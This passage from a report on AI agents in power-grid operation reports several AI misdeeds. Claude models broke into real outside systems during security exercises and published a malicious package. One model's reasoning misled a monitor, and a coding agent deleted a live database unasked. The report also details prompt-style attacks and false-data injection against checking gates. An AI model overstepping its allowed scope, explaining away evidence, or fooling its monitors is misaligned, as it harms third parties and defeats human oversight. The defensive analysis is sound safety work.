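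The replayed attacks were not adapted to each model, so the rates in the table are not worst cases. In a separate set of 574 runs per model, an AI attacker generated new messages for each model. GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 23.7 percent of these runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 percent. The mix of sessions was different, so these rates can't be compared directly with the replay rates, but Haiku had done best of the four models on replay and did worse than GPT-5.4-mini here. A utility that relied on the replay ranking could easily choose a model that is more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

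False authority was the most effective approach in those runs. It succeeded 37.8 percent of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 54.2 percent against Haiku, compared with 18.9 and 34.5 percent for invented urgency.

All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the plant is a text simulation with simplified physics. Lee and colleagues do not report testing a human crew on the same messages, so the results cannot show whether AI operators are easier to deceive than people. The test also measures only whether a team is deceived by false messages, not whether it ignores true ones. A team that ignored every outside message would probably score very well, even though it would be repeating FirstEnergy's mistake of dismissing accurate warnings.

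### Guardrails that depend on the model

NRT-Bench includes ten optional guardrails, such as requiring a second operator to agree to high-impact actions and checking the sender's signature. In the runs with newly generated attacks, turning on all ten reduced GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 27.1 to 20.2 percent, but Haiku's rose slightly, from 36.4 to 38.5 percent.

The contrast was sharpest when the plant started in a steady state and the safety adviser was active. Under those conditions, the guardrails cut GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 13 of 72 sessions to one, while Haiku's rose from 24 to 31. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails react to requests in a fixed format, and that Haiku more often wrote harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not catch.

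GPT-5.4-mini's improvement is too large to be due to chance, but Haiku's seven extra losses could be, so it is safer to conclude that the guardrails failed to protect Haiku than that they harmed it.

The adviser's effect varied too. In a steady plant with all guardrails on, adding the adviser reduced GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 15 sessions in 72 to one. When Haiku played the adviser, it approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-5.4-mini adviser had vetoed. When the plant instead started with a coolant leak and no guardrails, adding the adviser raised GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 17 to 29. That increase is harder to attribute to chance, although it is again one comparison among many.

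An adviser that helps during normal operation may therefore make things worse in an emergency, when a control room would need it most. A utility would have to test the exact combination of model, guardrails and adviser under emergency conditions, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

### Rules outside the model

A rule is more dependable if a separate program enforces it and the model cannot bypass that program. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested this with an assistant for transmission control rooms, connected to a simulated copy of the Greek grid. The model could only propose actions. A rule layer then checked that the tool was on an approved list, that the model had not exceeded its step limit, and that an operator had approved any action with side effects. The rule layer also copied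 the figures in each answer from the calculations, so the model could not make them up.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four models, for a total of 1,416 runs. The rules held in every run, including those with hostile text in the grid data and false claims of authority. The checks took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

Without the approval layer, one of the same models carried out all 45 gated actions without approval. In 36 of those runs, the model was doing what the user had asked, and nothing remained to make it wait for approval. The experiment shows that only the layer enforced approval and that the model's own caution did not replace it.

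The actions that required approval were also fairly harmless. They were a simulated line outage and two kinds of forecast, and none operated a breaker. A test script approved the proposals in place of an operator. The approval rule applied in only 180 of the 1,416 runs, so by the earlier rule of thumb its failure rate could still be as high as 1.7 percent. Only 14 of the 118 tasks were adversarial, and only one of those had instructions hidden in descriptions of grid equipment.

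A proposal can follow every rule and still be wrong. In three runs of a related test, the user asked for an outage simulation of two lines, but the model included only one in its proposal. The layer correctly held the proposal for approval, but it had no rule to detect the missing line. An operator would have had to notice the omission, and operators may not do so reliably.

NRT-Bench shows the same limit with higher stakes. Fixed rules sorted actions by potential impact and sent the more serious ones for approval, yet the teams still lost safety functions. A rule layer can stop every command its rules forbid, but to stop a harmful series of permitted commands, it would also have to check their physical effects.

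### Agents that took real systems for simulated ones

The clearest examples of misjudgement come from security exercises that went wrong. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during such exercises. The models were told to attack fictional targets and that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the statement about internet access was false, but it was an honest error, much like the tree crew's report in 2003.

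In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1 percent of the time.

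Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them to fit a conclusion it had already reached, much as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003.

Anthropic also re-ran parts of the incident with altered evidence. When stronger signs of a real network appeared just before the model committed to publishing the program, it mentioned that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without the stronger signs. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated one instead.

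A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped the model in 90 percent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A control-room agent that is told its limits only once, at the start of a shift, might similarly exceed them later.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope for the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An agent working on a power grid would make a similar mistake if it assumed it was allowed to operate every breaker it could reach.

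A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, went looking for other targets after its assigned one shut down on schedule. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but this was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point. When the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. A control-room agent probably needs a similar way to hand a task back to the operator.

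Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, the company had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

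The models were ordered to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, so the incidents do not show how an agent would behave on a grid. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. When Anthropic recreated the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in the recreation.

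Supervising an agent by reading its explanations can fail. Anthropic found that an automated monitor that did this would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

The best-documented outage caused by an AI agent outside testing seems to be the one at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database. According to the founder, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into an obstacle.

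*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The AI agent found an access key on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. The key gave access to the user's whole account, far more than the task needed. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered all the data and has since added the same delay to that interface.

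Railway has an interest in where the blame falls, but both it and the founder say that the agent deleted live data on its own initiative. Accounts conflict over a better-known outage at Amazon in December 2025. The Decoder relays a *Financial Times* report that an Amazon coding agent decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blames someone who set access permissions wrongly, and says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region. Both could be right, since an agent can choose a bad action that loose permissions then allow. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

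Reports of "AI outages" can also refer to failures involving faulty patches for security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) links some failures in November 2026 to such patches.

Only part of Railway's remedy would work on the grid. A delay would give someone time to check planned switching for mistakes, but an order to prevent a cascade cannot wait 48 hours. A utility also cannot restore a blacked-out city from a backup copy. The narrower access key is the more useful lesson because it would have confined the agent's mistake to the test environment.

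### Whether a command reaches live equipment

An agent cannot tell from its data alone whether its commands will move real equipment. A good training simulator resembles the control room as closely as possible, and a digital twin may run on real measurements without being connected to any breaker.

An agent could check whether its data are live by comparing the grid frequency they report with a reading from an independent meter. Frequency is nearly the same at every socket across an interconnected grid and changes slightly and unpredictably from second to second, so a close match would show that the data were live. It would not show where the agent's commands went, because measurements and commands can take different paths. The agent could test the command path only by sending a command, which is the risk it is trying to avoid.

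An agent that has been told it is in a simulation could still weigh the evidence. Suppose it puts the chance of a live connection at 1 percent, then sees three independent signs, each five times as likely on a live system as in a simulation. The odds rise from 1:99 to 125:99, a 56 percent chance that the system is live. If the agent explains away each sign as part of a realistic simulation, as Mythos 5 did, its estimate stays at 1 percent.

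Some actions are too harmful to take even if there is only a 1 percent chance that the target is real. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its target, the model estimated a 5 percent chance that the target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to between 1 and 2 percent. If blacking out a district by mistake is 10,000 times as bad as failing an exercise, a 1 percent chance of a live connection makes the expected harm 100 times the benefit. An agent should therefore treat every command as if it will reach the real grid. Doing so takes little away from an exercise, which is meant to show what the agent would do on the real grid.

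An agent may also make the opposite mistake and take a real emergency for an exercise, because it will encounter most of its severe emergencies in training and tests. Treating every situation as real protects against this too.

Engineers can mostly prevent confusion between live systems and simulations without relying on the agent's judgement. They can give a test agent no network route to the live system, and issue separate access keys for testing and operation, each valid only in its own environment. If an agent can send commands to the live system, the system that carries those commands can show it "live" or "simulation" immediately before each action, because Anthropic's reminders worked best at that point.

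The label has to come from the command path itself, because a description that people write in advance can be wrong, as the description of the network was in Anthropic's tests. Labels can be wrong too, so a utility would need to check them whenever it installs or reconfigures the system. It could send a command to a breaker that carries no load while a technician at the substation watches whether the breaker moves.

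## False data that deceives both the agent and its checker

An agent that knows it is connected to the live grid can still act on false readings. When an attacker supplies those readings, the attack is called manipulation of view. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020) warns that deceived operators may do the damage themselves by issuing the wrong commands.

The usual protection is a second check, but if the checker relies on the same false information as the agent, both can agree on an unsafe action. An attacker could cause this shared-evidence failure, and so could an honest error such as the wrong line status at MISO in 2003.

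### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, targeted the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Their rotors spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute, and too much gas pressure or the wrong speed can break them. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions of Stuxnet that attacked the rotors in different ways.

The earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings inside the plant's industrial controllers. It then closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and replayed the recording in a loop while the pressure rose. The operators' screens would have shown normal operation, and any alarm software would have received the same readings. The plant's own protection program kept running on the recorded data, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

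The operators, the alarm software and the protection program would all have detected no problem. That would not have shown that the plant was fine, because all three relied on the same 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings.

Whether this version did much damage is less certain. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found the same record-and-replay design in the code but consider its success unclear. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than usual breakage would explain. Stuxnet may have been the cause, but the attackers had a second version by then.

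The second version changed the rotors' speed, first to 84,600 revolutions a minute and about a month later to almost a standstill and back. Langner found that it suspended the normal control program, although many accounts say that it also replayed recorded readings. So any screen that took its speed readings from the controller would have kept showing the last normal value. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen value would have looked right. Staff in the centrifuge hall might have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

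An AI agent that read only the controllers' data would have received the same false readings. It might have noticed the loop, since real readings contain random variations that do not repeat exactly every 21 seconds. The frozen speed would have been harder to spot, and an attacker could also add fresh random variation to a false reading. The sound in the hall was better evidence because it did not pass through the controllers. MITRE ATT&CK likewise recommends checking data through a channel separate from the main one.

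### Readings that agree with one another

Grid operators have some protection against false readings because their meters take overlapping measurements, so a wrong reading from one meter will usually not fit the others. Software called a state estimator fits an estimate of the grid's state to the readings, then calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. If the residuals are too large, the software flags bad data.

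*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker can get around this test. The test checks only whether the measurements agree with one another, so false readings can pass if they are consistent with some other possible state of the grid.

Suppose two lines from separate power plants feed a town. Line A carries 60 MW, although it is rated for 50 MW, and line B carries 40 MW. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the town's total demand. The meters are equally accurate but slightly off, so they read 61, 41 and 99 MW. The line readings add up to 102 MW, 3 MW more than the third meter shows. The best estimate spreads this difference equally over the three meters.

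| Situation | Readings: A, B, total (MW) | Estimated flows: A, B (MW) | Residuals (MW) | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61, 41, 99 | 60, 40 | 1, 1, −1 | 3 |
| Attacker lowers A's reading by 30 | 31, 41, 99 | 40, 50 | −9, −9, 9 | 243 |
| Attacker lowers A's reading and the total by 30 | 31, 41, 69 | 30, 40 | 1, 1, −1 | 3 |

If the alarm threshold is 30, the test detects the attack that changes one meter but not the one that changes two. After the two-meter attack, the residuals are unchanged and the estimated load on line A is well below the line's rating. The altered readings are consistent with the town using 70 MW, which is possible but not its actual demand.

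In a simplified linear model of the grid, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, H is a matrix that converts the state into expected readings, and e is meter error. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, the estimated state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as the old one whatever c is. In the example, c is a change of −30 MW on line A and none on line B, so Hc is −30, 0 and −30 for the three meters.

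Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on a standard test grid with 300 buses (points where lines, generators and customers connect) and 1,122 meters. An attacker who falsified the readings of only ten meters could usually put a chosen error into one part of the grid's estimated state.

Such an attack is harder to carry out on a real grid. In a longer paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes with maintenance and outages. The attacker must also reach meters in protected substations or alter their data in transit to the estimator. The linear model is less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something odd.

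An AI agent might notice too. In the example, demand falls by 30 MW for no apparent reason, and an agent could compare this with evidence from outside the attacked meters, such as the weather and the demand forecast. But an agent that only repeated the residual test would find nothing wrong.

### Physics models as gates

In several designs for AI agents on the grid, the agent proposes an action, a physics model calculates its effect, and a gate releases the action only if the result stays within limits. These designs check more than the rule layer that Mylonas and colleagues tested, which mainly checked permissions.

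*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a gate of this kind, built for a small test grid with 14 buses. The gate calculates the power flows that would result from each proposed action. It blocks actions that would overload a line, cut off part of the grid, exceed a generator's limits or disconnect too many customers, and refers them to a person, along with the reason for the block. The check usually takes less than a millisecond.

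To test the gate, Rafy replaced the language model with a random generator that chose an unsafe action 84 percent of the time under attack. In 500 such trials, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the gate released none of them. A filter that looked for suspicious wording in the agent's input let 210 through. The gate has an advantage because its calculation does not depend on why the agent proposed the action.

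Rafy acknowledges that the perfect score has a narrow meaning. The same physics model and data determined both which actions counted as unsafe and which ones the gate should block. The score therefore shows that the program followed its own rules, without testing whether those rules matched a real grid.

Rafy therefore also tested the gate with wrong data. When the lines' real ratings were 20 percent below those in the model, the gate accepted 30 percent of the unsafe actions. When the model's ratings were only 5 percent too high, it still accepted 10 percent. If the model rates a line at 100 MW but the line can safely carry only 80 MW, the gate will accept any action that leaves it carrying 90 MW. An agent that looks up the same rating will also consider the action safe.

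An error of 20 percent in a line's rating is realistic, since the two emergency ratings in use for the Sammis-Star line in 2003 differed by almost that much. In Rafy's test, errors of up to 20 percent in the measured loads did less harm, partly because errors at different places can offset each other. The checker accepted 5.6 percent of unsafe actions with these load errors.

The test covered single actions in a simplified model that ignores voltage limits. It also left out deliberately falsified data, so it could not show how the gate would perform against an attacker who knew how to deceive it.

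### A gate that reads other meters

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested that situation on a simulated local distribution circuit with 123 buses and 26 solar power systems. The grid operator limits how much power the solar systems may export, because too much raises the voltage. Each proposed action was a request to relax those limits, and it was unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the circuit above 105 percent of nominal.

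Xia generated 1,654 requests, some with correct data and others with attacks or errors in the operator's records. All of them would bring the voltage close to the limit, making the test harder than everyday operation. Xia hid the true state of the circuit from the gates and used it only to score their decisions.

The ordinary gate combined a physics model with tests for bad data. On correct data, it approved only 3 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 percent of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who controlled the readings that the solar systems sent through their manufacturers' cloud services. The attacker changed the readings to lower the estimated voltage while disturbing the residuals as little as possible. With these false readings, the ordinary gate approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests.

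In a typical attack, the largest change to any reported solar voltage was only about half a percent. Local circuits have few other live measurements, and the operator's forecasts of customers' demand can easily be off by 30 percent, so the operator had little to check the solar data against. Similarly, if the town in the earlier example had no meter for its total demand, it would have two readings for two unknown flows, and the estimate would fit any pair of readings perfectly.

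Xia's alternative gate requests readings from four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker does not control. It chooses the meters where the action should raise the voltage most, adds the predicted rise to each reading, and checks whether each total stays within the limit. If so, it carries out a quarter or half of the action as a trial and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction. A request has to pass the ordinary gate and all these checks.

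| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under the attack | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate that asks the solar systems again | 94% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Gate with independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Querying the solar systems again barely helped because the attacker could repeat the same false values. Safety margins helped only by blocking so many safe requests that the gate became impractical.

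Rejecting 22 percent of safe requests is a drawback, but all of those requests were within 1 percent of the voltage limit. Without the trial step, the gate rejected 56 percent of safe requests within a quarter of a percent of the limit and only 1 percent of those furthest from it. For solar exports, a wrongly rejected request wastes some energy or takes up an operator's time. The same rejection rate could be dangerous for emergency actions. The gate would also be too slow once a cascade had begun, because requesting meter readings takes minutes.

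### Why the meters must overrule the estimate

Xia found that checking the four extra readings directly blocked more unsafe requests than giving them to the state estimator, which works out the most likely state. At settings meant to reject the same share of safe requests, the gate that checked the readings directly approved 8 percent of unsafe requests, while the estimator with the extra readings approved 32 percent.

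The difference arises because an estimator computes a compromise between conflicting readings, so four meters with true readings have limited influence against many false solar readings with similar stated accuracy. In Xia's tests, the extra readings typically corrected only 16 percent of the voltage error the attacker had introduced at the metered locations.

Suppose the true voltage is 104.5 percent of nominal and an action would raise it by 1 point, to 105.5. The attacker has lowered the estimated voltage to 103.8, so the ordinary gate predicts 104.8 and approves the action. If the extra readings correct 16 percent of the 0.7-point error, the estimate rises to about 103.9 and the prediction to about 104.9, which still passes. The direct check adds 1 point to the meter's reading of about 104.5, gets about 105.5, and rejects the action.

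A gate that only looked for discrepancies between the meter readings and the estimate still approved 58 percent of unsafe requests, because an error large enough to hide a violation could be small compared with the meters' own inaccuracy.

The estimator can do almost as well as the direct check if engineers set it beforehand to give all the solar data very little weight, but they have to know which data to distrust. In the same comparison, this version approved 10 percent of unsafe requests. When the attacker controlled only the solar systems that had made the request, this estimator did better than the direct check because many of the other solar readings were still correct. The direct check is safer when a whole channel may be false.

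### Attacks designed for the new gate

The first attacks targeted the ordinary gate, so Xia also let the attacker prepare for each of the other gates. This exposed a serious flaw in the new gate, which took voltages from independent meters but still calculated the expected voltage rise from the output the solar systems reported.

Suppose a solar power system can produce 100 kW, but its export limit holds it to 20 kW. The action would let it produce 80 kW more. If the attacker falsely reports the system's current output as 95 kW, the physics model calculates that the system can add only 5 kW and predicts a very small rise in voltage. Under attacks of this kind, the gate approved 87 percent of unsafe requests.

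Xia closed this loophole by calculating the rise from the export limits the operator had set, which the attacker could not change. In a test on new requests, the corrected gate approved 11 percent of unsafe requests when the attacker targeted the ordinary gate and 20 percent when the attacker targeted the corrected gate. The estimator with the extra meter readings approved 78 percent under attacks designed for it.

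Most of the attacks that still worked caused only slight violations. Of the requests that would push the voltage more than half a percent over the limit, fewer than 2 percent got through. However, the simulated attacker chose from only 18 prepared attacks for each request, and one with more time might find better attacks and raise the success rate above 20 percent.

### Wrong records

The most persistent failures involved no attacker. Distribution circuits usually have three live conductors, called phases, and a small solar system may connect to only one of them. If the utility's records show the wrong phase, the physics model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor.

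With such errors in the records, the ordinary gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests. The gate with independent meters and a trial step approved 12 percent, a much smaller improvement than it achieved against false solar data. Its meters sent correct readings, but the records of which phase each meter was on came from the same source as the faulty model.

The trial step helped because it tested how the real circuit responded. But when the gate could safely try only a quarter of the action, the difference between the predicted and actual change was often too small to distinguish from meter error. A larger trial would make the difference easier to detect but could push the voltage over the limit.

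Other errors were easier to catch. When the records listed the wrong position for a switch, the bad-data tests stopped every request, safe or unsafe, and would have continued to do so until someone corrected the records.

### What the Claude agents did

Xia expected AI agents to fail the same way as the ordinary gate, since they had the same estimate and physics model. The study tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in November 2026. The agents could also read independent meters and try part of an action, but nobody had told them to do either.

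The agents did much better than expected. Without any gate, they read the independent meters in 89 to 100 percent of runs, noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or referred the unsafe requests. None of their decisions caused a violation in 174 runs with unsafe requests and false solar data. A simple program that trusted the estimate approved all of those requests.

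This is good evidence that current agents can notice a conflict between sources. But the tools labelled where each piece of data came from and offered an independent source, which probably made the check more obvious than in many control rooms. The attackers also did not adapt to what the agents checked. The agents' caution also held back power in the safe cases with correct data, where they released only 68 to 76 percent of the amount requested. The independent-meter gate released 96 percent when it checked the simple program's requests.

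The checks also depended on which meters, if any, the agents chose to read. Xia added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar systems, saying that verification was unnecessary. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar systems rather than where the voltage would rise most. Opus approved none. There were too few approvals to rank the models, but they show that a single sentence can be enough to make an agent skip a check.

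Wrong phase records led to violations in four of 23 unsafe requests for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus. Writing the checking procedure into the agents' instructions did not clearly help. Violations fell to one for Haiku but rose to four for Sonnet and two for Opus. Some unsafe actions passed every check in the written procedure.

Xia applied the independent-meter gate to the decisions the agents had made without it. The gate blocked all three approvals that had followed the note. Across all conditions, one of the eight violations remained, in a case with a wrong phase record.

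In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could choose whether to use the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93 percent of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku caused 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the gate was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet caused 11 and 14. These differences could easily be due to chance. The gate had approved nearly all of the actions that caused these violations, mostly because the phase records were wrong.

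A compulsory gate is still worth having because it protects against the occasional agent that skips the check. But once agents use the gate reliably, requiring it adds little, and the utility would gain more from correcting its phase records.

### When agreement is evidence

A checker's approval is informative only if the checker approves safe actions much more often than unsafe ones. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's proposals near the voltage limit are unsafe. With correct data, Xia's ordinary gate approves 3 percent of the unsafe proposals and 97 percent of the safe ones. Its approval therefore lowers the chance that a proposal is unsafe from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent.

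Under the first attack, the same gate approves 95 percent of the unsafe proposals. If it still approves 97 percent of the safe ones, an approved proposal has a 9.8 percent chance of being unsafe, so the operator learns almost nothing from the approval. The gate with independent meters approves 3.1 percent of unsafe proposals and 78 percent of safe ones, so a proposal it approves has about a 0.4 percent chance of being unsafe.

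The ordinary gate's approval is therefore good evidence that the agent has not miscalculated or followed a hidden instruction, because such mistakes leave the gate's data intact, but it is poor evidence that the data are correct. More generally, agreement between two systems helps rule out errors that could have affected one without the other.

Two systems may be less independent than they look. Even if they use different software, they may rely on the same measurements, or on the same records of where the meters are when their measurements differ. Even separate computers may share a fault. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that introduced small errors into engineering calculations. It could spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine might well have got the same wrong answer.

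A utility can look for such connections by tracing every number behind an approval to its source, including the numbers the checker uses internally, but it is easy to miss one. Xia designed a gate to avoid relying on the solar systems' data, yet it still used their own reports of their current output until the tailored attacks exposed the problem.

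## Whether a human operator's approval is a real check

Many designs for AI on the grid give a person the final check. The argument is that an operator who approves each consequential action before the agent carries it out will catch the agent's errors. Khuhro lists "human-in-the-loop by design" among five traits of useful grid AI, so that the operator keeps final authority. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a grid assistant, GAIA, that gives advice and leaves the final decisions to human dispatchers.

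An operator's approval is a real check only if the operator has information that does not come from the agent, enough time to use it, the skill to judge the proposal and the willingness to refuse it. If any of these is missing, the log will still show an approval, but it may mean very little.

### How many errors a reviewer lets through

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 10,000 proposals and gets 1 in 100 wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer who checks separate data misses 20 percent of the errors, while one who reads only the agent's summary misses 70 percent.

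| Reviewer | Errors approved if the agent errs in 1 of 100 proposals | Errors approved if it errs in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 10 |
| Reads only the agent's summary | 70 | 7 |
| Checks separate data | 20 | 2 |

The reviewer who reads only the summary lets through 3.5 times as many errors as the one with separate data. A utility might not notice the difference, because even someone who approved everything would be right 99 percent of the time.

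The table's figures hold only if reviewers stay just as careful as the agent improves. Suppose a new version halves the agent's errors to 50 in 10,000, and the careful reviewer comes to trust it and reads only the summary. Then 35 errors get through instead of 20. For fewer than 20 to get through, the new version would have to cut the agent's errors by a factor of more than 3.5.

### Information from outside the agent

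If an operator's screens show the same false readings that misled the agent, the operator cannot catch the error by checking those screens more carefully. Even when separate information is available, the operator has to look for it.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, question the agent and run their own tests. They resolved only 28 of 71 such errors.

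That is a miss rate of 61 percent, closer to the rate assumed for the summary reader, even though these participants had access to everything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five. A utility therefore cannot rely on operators to report when their review was too shallow.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other evidence. In 2003, for example, the operators discounted telephone calls because their alarm screen was quiet. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. It attributed omission errors, in which people miss an event that the aid has not flagged, to the presence of the aid rather than to general carelessness. The aid also modestly improved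 performance on events where it worked correctly.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* distinguishes incorrect advice from missing advice. An approval step can catch only incorrect advice. If an agent overlooks an overload and proposes nothing, the operator has nothing to refuse, so someone has to monitor the grid independently of the agent's proposals.

### Time and attention

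In a fast cascade, the operator may have no time to review the agent's proposals. On an ordinary day, the time available depends on how many proposals the agent makes. Twenty proposals an hour leave three minutes for each, even if the operator does nothing else.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the code, so the difference overstates how long it takes to find an error. Still, if each check takes several minutes, an operator who receives a new proposal every three minutes can't keep up.

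An operator's attention also fades even when there is enough time to review each proposal. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. If an operator reviews 20 proposals a shift and 1 in 100 is wrong, an error will appear about once every five shifts. If the agent is more accurate and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, an error will appear about once every 50 shifts.

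A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, so the effect needs to be tested in a larger study.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether someone is paying attention. The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish participants who caught errors from those who missed them. Those who caught errors spent 62 percent of their time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed them, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Requiring operators to keep a log would not solve this because, as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

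### Skill that fades with disuse

People who supervise an automatic system instead of controlling the process themselves may lose track of what is happening, gradually lose skill, and respond slowly or badly when the system fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built a mental picture of its condition and what they expected to happen next. An operator who only approves proposals has less reason to build that picture, but may need it within minutes when an unusual proposal arrives.

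Operators also lose the ability to run the grid themselves, though more slowly. Skills deteriorate without practice, and people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. The dispatchers who review AI agents in today's grid trials likewise learned their job without such agents, so a successful trial may overstate how well the next generation will catch errors.

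Among the programmers, beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this also holds in control rooms, years of using an agent will not make up for an operator's lack of knowledge about the grid.

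General training in decision-making may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and in AI, but the academy also selects its students, so training may not explain the whole difference.

Bainbridge argued that if a utility uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the person cannot check every step as it happens. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, which she called "an impossible task".

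A human operator's approval can be a real check on some grid decisions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An operator may not be able to search thousands of switching options for one that relieves an overload, but can run a power flow calculation on the option the agent chose. Approval is a weaker check when the agent reports that no dangerous pair of line outages exists, because the operator would have to repeat the whole search to verify that claim.

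### The willingness to refuse

People may approve an agent's actions even when they are free to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent handling everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request, or 40 percent.

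A second group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions were still made later. Each person received about 11 approval requests instead of 18, but 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60 percent) still went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. Fewer requests did not by themselves make people more careful.

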